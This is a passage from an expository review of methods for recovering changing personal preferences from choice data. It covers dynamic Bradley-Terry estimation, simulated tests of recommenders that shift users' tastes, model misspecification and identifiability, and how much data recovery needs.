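Karlé and Tyagi (2021), in *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model*, estimate the scores at a given time by averaging comparisons made at nearby times. They assume the probability that one item is preferred to another changes smoothly, and prove that the estimates converge as the numbers of items and observation times grow. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) seeks guarantees that hold even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

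These results don't contradict the limits on tracking Ana. The proofs assume that scores change smoothly, so they hardly move within a short enough window, and that the amount of data near each moment can grow without limit. But Ana's taste takes a new random step every night, and she clicks only once before the next one. Pooling all readers' clicks could provide enough data for each day, but the scores would then describe the readers as a group, and opposite changes in individual readers' tastes can cancel out.

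*Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (Lu, Shi and Tian, 2025) also pools across items, by grouping items with similar scores and treating each group as one. In a simulation with 20 items, this cut the mean squared error from 0.128 to 0.047. In a harder simulation, grouping items but ignoring time gave an error of 0.217, compared with 0.121 for following time without grouping. Pooling across time therefore helps only while the scores stay nearly the same.

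Grouping could also help with one person, since Ana's choice between a tennis article and an election report gives some information about her taste for football. But the simulation had about 950 comparisons in every window, roughly five for each of the 190 pairs that 20 items form. At one choice a day, Ana would need more than two and a half years to make that many, and her tastes would have to stay almost constant throughout.

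## How well do fitted models recover preferences that are known?

An analyst who uses Ana's clicks to estimate her preference over time can't check the estimate, because nobody has a record of what she preferred. Researchers therefore test their methods on simulated people. They write a program that gives each person a preference, changes it according to a rule they choose, and generates choices from it. They run the method on the choices alone and compare its estimates with the true preferences.

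A test on simulated choices can show whether a method works when its assumptions hold, how much data it needs, and how badly it fails when a researcher breaks an assumption. It can't show that real people behave like the simulated ones. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) lists differences between its simulated shoppers and real ones, who can smell a rose before buying it, learn from experience and make mistakes when hurried. If hurry only makes all choices noisier to the same degree, the same model still fits, with every weight scaled down, but if shoppers' tastes drift as they learn, the simulated choice probabilities are wrong.

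### An artificial audience

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test their proposal for estimating preference shifts before deploying a recommender. Each user's preference and each item are directions on a circle. An item that points the same way as the preference is worth 1 to the user, one at right angles is worth 0, and one that points the opposite way is worth −1. The users' initial preferences are centred on 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

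Users choose by the logit rule, adjusted for how common each kind of item is on the menu. The rule's scale ($\mu$ in the earlier notation) depends on the user's preference, and is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. A user therefore favours a perfectly matching item over an opposite one by odds of about 7 to 1 at 80° and about 3,000 to 1 at 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it has an incentive to move people towards 270°.

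Preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. After each menu, users expect future menus to contain even more of whatever was most common on it. They then tend to adopt a preference that the expected menus would satisfy, although their present preference has 90 per cent of the weight in the decision. A user shown sport for a month would expect more sport and drift towards liking it.

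The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each and used 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. Their estimator, a small transformer, takes a user's past menus and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over her next preference. The assumed choice rule converts this distribution into probabilities for her next choice. Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices users made, without using their preferences as data.

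As a benchmark, Carroll and colleagues calculated the exact probability of each preference using the true law of change. No estimator with the same record could do better on average. On the validation data, the transformer predicted preferences about as well as this benchmark, so it lost little accuracy by having to learn the law. It may still not have known each user's preference precisely, because even exact inference leaves uncertainty when choices are noisy.

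The transformer also predicted well how the preferences of 1,000 users would spread out under a recommender that showed items at random. This was a fairly easy test on a new recommender, because half of the trajectories came from a system that showed an even mix of items 80 per cent of the time, and the random recommender always showed such a mix.

The estimates were somewhat worse on the harder task of working out what an individual user's preferences would have been if she had used a different recommender from the start. The method first infers her initial preference from her later choices, but it doesn't recover the rest of her initial state, such as what she expected future menus to contain.

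### Scoring recommenders with estimated preferences

The researchers also tested using these estimates to compare recommenders, as a designer would. They scored each recommender by adding up three measures of how much users valued the items they chose. The first measure uses users' preferences at the time of each choice, the second their initial preferences, and the third the preferences they would have developed under the random recommender. A recommender that increases engagement by changing people's tastes does well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

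They trained two recommenders to maximise only the first measure and two to maximise all three, which penalises large shifts. In each pair, they trained one on the simulated users and the other on the transformer's model of those users.

| Recommender | Score with true preferences | Score with estimated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
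| Trained on the model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the model, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly rank the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one in each pair, but they understate the difference. For the recommenders trained on the users, the penalty raised the true score by 9.7 points and the estimated score by 6.0. The estimates also put the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order, although their true scores were only half a point apart.

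The largest error in the first row comes from the third measure. The items users chose were worth −1.09 in total under the preferences they would have developed with random menus, but the estimate was 2.05. A designer relying on the estimate would think users would have quite liked these items without the recommender's influence, when they would have disliked them overall. The method can flag a recommender that shifts preferences a lot, but these errors make it risky to use for choosing between two similar recommenders or deciding whether a shift is small enough to accept.

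Carroll and colleagues point out that they chose a setting in which a recommender trained for long-term engagement would manipulate its users. Recommenders may differ much less in other settings, which would make them harder to rank.

### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

The transformer's estimates depend on a choice rule that the researchers supply. They explain in their appendix that the problem seems too difficult without this or some other assumption. The standard algorithm for hidden Markov models can learn the choice probabilities and the transition law together, but they object that it assumes linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size. The objection about linearity is fairly weak, since a transition matrix can describe any law of change among a finite number of states. The objection about size is more serious, because nobody knows how many states are needed to model a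 real user.

One experiment tested the effect of a wrong rule by giving the transformer the wrong values of $\mu$ around the circle. With moderately wrong values, the transformer still predicted preferences about as well as exact inference with the correct rule, but larger errors in $\mu$ made its predictions worse. The validation loss on choices, which measures how improbable the model found the choices users made, was a good guide to the error in the predicted preferences. This is useful because a company could calculate that loss from real data but could never calculate the preference error itself.

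The loss could reveal a wrong $\mu$ partly because every preference in the simulation has length 1, so the utilities can't shrink to compensate as they can in an ordinary logit model. The test also used the logit form throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen if users chose out of habit or overlooked part of the menu.

### What the assumed form contributes

Even with the right choice rule, the choices may not determine the distribution of preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that several beliefs about a user's preference can imply exactly the same choice probabilities. They report that this caused no problem in their experiments, and credit the form they chose for those beliefs, a weighted mixture of four Von Mises distributions, each a single smooth hump on the circle.

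To see how much such a form can matter, suppose that $\mu = 1$ everywhere and the menu contains equal amounts of every kind of item. In one population, preferences are spread evenly around the circle. The other has five kinds of user, in equal numbers, with preferences 72° apart. The probability of choosing any given kind of item differs between the two populations by less than 0.05 per cent of its value. With one choice from each user, an analyst would need about 100 million users to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right population.

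A mixture of four humps can describe the even spread but not five separate groups. An analyst who used it would therefore report something close to an even spread for both populations. That would be quite wrong for the second, and almost nothing in the choices would reveal the error. The mixture suited the simulated users because they began near one direction and mostly drifted towards one of two others. Using it for real users requires a separate assumption that it suits them too.

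Assumptions about how preferences move over time have a similar effect. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) recovers a whole path of preferences by balancing how well it explains each decision against a penalty on change,

$$\lambda \sum_t d(u_t, u_{t-1}),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the fact that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. One of its methods picks the explanation in which the reward function switches the fewest times.

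Suppose an analyst knows that Ana's utilities for sport and politics were equal on Monday and that sport's was higher by 3 on Thursday, but the app offered neither on the days between. If $d$ is the squared distance, a steady rise of 0, 1, 2, 3 has the smallest penalty. Minimising the number of switches instead gives a single jump of 3, on any of the three nights. If $d$ is the absolute distance, the steady rise and the jump have the same penalty. All these paths fit her choices perfectly, so the method alone determines whether the analyst reports a gradual or a sudden change.

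### Why better prediction is not enough

Carroll and colleagues suggest that we can be more confident in a model's estimates of preferences if it predicts behaviour well. Testing predictions can expose a bad model, as the validation loss did. But observationally equivalent models have the same expected loss, so this test can't distinguish between them, however much data the analyst collects.

For the readers who repeat the previous day's pick 66 per cent of the time, models based on a hidden taste that they always follow and on a one-day habit both give an average loss of 0.64 per click (using natural logarithms). A larger validation set can't separate the two models, but assigning Monday's article at random could.

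Predictive accuracy can also be a poor guide to the true model when the candidates are similar. *Theory as data compression* (2026) simulated how people value delayed rewards under two formulas, hyperbolic discounting and a more flexible alternative, with 1,000 datasets for each setting. It then tested whether standard criteria could identify the formula that had generated the data. Cross-validation, which judges a model by its predictions of data left out of the fitting, became less reliable as the noise increased. Minimum description length, a criterion that favours simpler models, identified hyperbolic data almost perfectly. But it also tended to select the hyperbolic formula when the flexible one was true and the two curves were close, so part of its success came from a general bias towards the simpler formula.

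*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated agent's goal changes. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid, heading for a goal in one corner or giving up and returning to the opposite corner. Each time it meets a barrier, a hidden frustration counter rises by one. The probability that it switches goals is 0.15 times the counter, up to 0.9, and the counter resets after a switch.

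The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories and fitted several models. One assumed that the probability of switching goals depends only on the current goal, which is false here because frustration builds up. On held-out data, this model came close to the best model's likelihood, but it was worse at recovering the reward that the agent pursued after giving up. Comparing only the models' predictions could have hidden this difference.

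A model can be the best description of real choices and still have parameters that are hard to recover. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compared models of how 73 people learn what others value, with between one and nine parameters. The researchers simulated choices with known parameters and refitted each model. The correlation between true and recovered parameters fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. The seven-parameter model had the best BIC, a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, but its correlation was only 0.63. Its weights on self-interest and altruism had correlations of 0.83 and 0.86, so some of its other parameters must have had much lower ones. These parameters stayed fixed, and a parameter that changes over time is usually harder to recover.

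### Fitting the wrong model on purpose

Wang and colleagues, who separate lasting tastes from responses to circumstances, measured how much a wrong assumption about the way parts of a preference influence one another worsens the results. They generated data in which these influences are polynomial, then fitted the correct form and two wrong ones, repeating each comparison ten times.

| Fitted form | Error in the recovered mechanism (mean squared) | Error in its coefficients (root mean squared) |
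|---|---|---|
| Polynomial (correct) | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Linear | 3.12 | 0.40 |
| No influence between parts | 4.83 | 0.29 |

Both wrong forms did badly, though which was worse depends on the measure. In a separate test on synthetic recommendation data, removing the polynomial mechanism reduced the share of relevant items in the top 20 recommendations by only about 6 per cent. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a recommender can lose most of its accuracy in modelling preferences and still recommend fairly well.

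Other tests vary how the parameters change over time. *Neural superstatistics for Bayesian estimation of dynamic cognitive models* trained a neural network to estimate the three parameters of a drift-diffusion model, assuming that they follow random walks. It then applied the network to four scenarios, each with 200 datasets of 400 time points. The parameters followed random walks in only one scenario. In the other three, they were constant, fluctuated around a constant value, or jumped at three points.

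Constant and jumping parameters are useful tests because assuming the wrong law of change can do little harm in one case and produce false confidence in the other. The Kalman filter for Ana's daily ratings assumes that her taste drifts with a variance of 0.01 a night. If her taste is really constant, the estimate will still wander around it with a standard deviation of 0.22. But the filter reports a standard error of 0.31, so its error band will usually include the constant value, and a careful analyst wouldn't conclude that her taste had changed. If her taste instead jumps by 1, the estimate will lag, and the new value will lie outside the 95 per cent band for about the first five ratings, on average.

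Researchers can consider a range of alternative laws instead of guessing one. In *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, Ertian Chen (2025) starts with an assumed law for the hidden variable, allows departures from it, and calculates the highest and lowest values that a result could then take. Chen applies the method to demand for new cars in three European countries and to the working hours of New York taxi drivers. For a news app, such bounds could show whether a claim about the effect of sport-heavy menus still holds if the assumed transition law is slightly wrong, but not which law is right.

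### How much data recovery takes

Dew and Fan tested their model of grocery shoppers on data generated from the model itself. They simulated 100 customers choosing among six brands in each of five product categories, with 20 choices per customer in each of 10 periods. The model very closely recovered the curves that all customers share. It also tracked individual customers' changing tastes, but with much more uncertainty. This is because it can use every customer's choices to estimate the shared curves, but only a customer's own choices to estimate how strongly she follows them.

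The real data were sparser in one respect, since the 141 shoppers averaged 723 purchases over 48 quarters, or about 15 a quarter across six categories. Because the simulated shoppers followed the model exactly, the test shows that the method can recover tastes that follow a few shared smooth curves, but it is no evidence that real tastes do.

Recording something besides choices can help more than simplifying the model. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* studies people learning which response is correct. They can remember the answer or build up a tendency through repeated rewards. Both lead to the same choices, so a model of choices alone can fail to distinguish them. A larger model that also explains response times recovered its parameters better, including those it shared with the simpler model, even though the simpler model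 was fitted to data it had generated itself. The result doesn't directly concern changing tastes, but an analyst faces the same kind of problem when habit and preference both make Ana open sport.

### Checks on real people

None of these studies compared a real person's recovered trajectory with a separate measure of what that person preferred at the time. Dew and Fan fitted their model to the first 44 quarters of purchases, judged it by its forecasts for the last four, and chose the number of shared curves by how well the model predicted held-out data. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) trained a network to infer the parameters of artificial learners from their choices between two options, then tested how well the approach predicted unseen behaviour. These are tests of prediction, so they can't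 distinguish a recovered preference from another explanation that predicts the same choices equally well.

Sheng and colleagues applied their method to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze in the dark and found three goals, which they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. The estimated changes of goal lined up with the mice's visits to the water port and the entrance. This is encouraging, but the model was fitted to behaviour that included those visits. The researchers also penalised frequent switching, which they had not done in their grid experiment, so the recovered phases are neat partly because of the penalties.

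Making the simulated people more realistic doesn't fill this gap. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calibrates simulated users of recommender systems against real interaction logs. It gives each user three hidden states that change over time, and aligns the simulated paths of these states with reference paths inferred from the logs. But the model defines the states in both sets of paths, so a close match doesn't show that real users have such states.

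A news app could check the estimates directly by asking some readers, on randomly chosen days, to make twenty choices at one sitting, and keeping those choices out of the data used for fitting. If readers follow their taste with probability 0.9, the majority of the twenty choices would almost always match that day's preference, and the analyst could compare that majority with the preference estimated from the daily clicks. This check assumes that choices at the sitting reflect the same taste as ordinary clicks. Asking readers what they care about would avoid that assumption, but people may not report their preferences accurately.

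Researchers could also control the preference, much as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl controlled which goods their students could consider. They could pay participants a different amount for each option and change the amounts over time without telling the analyst, who would try to recover the changing payments from the choices. This would test the method on real people's mistakes, habits and lapses of attention, but it wouldn't show how tastes change without payment.
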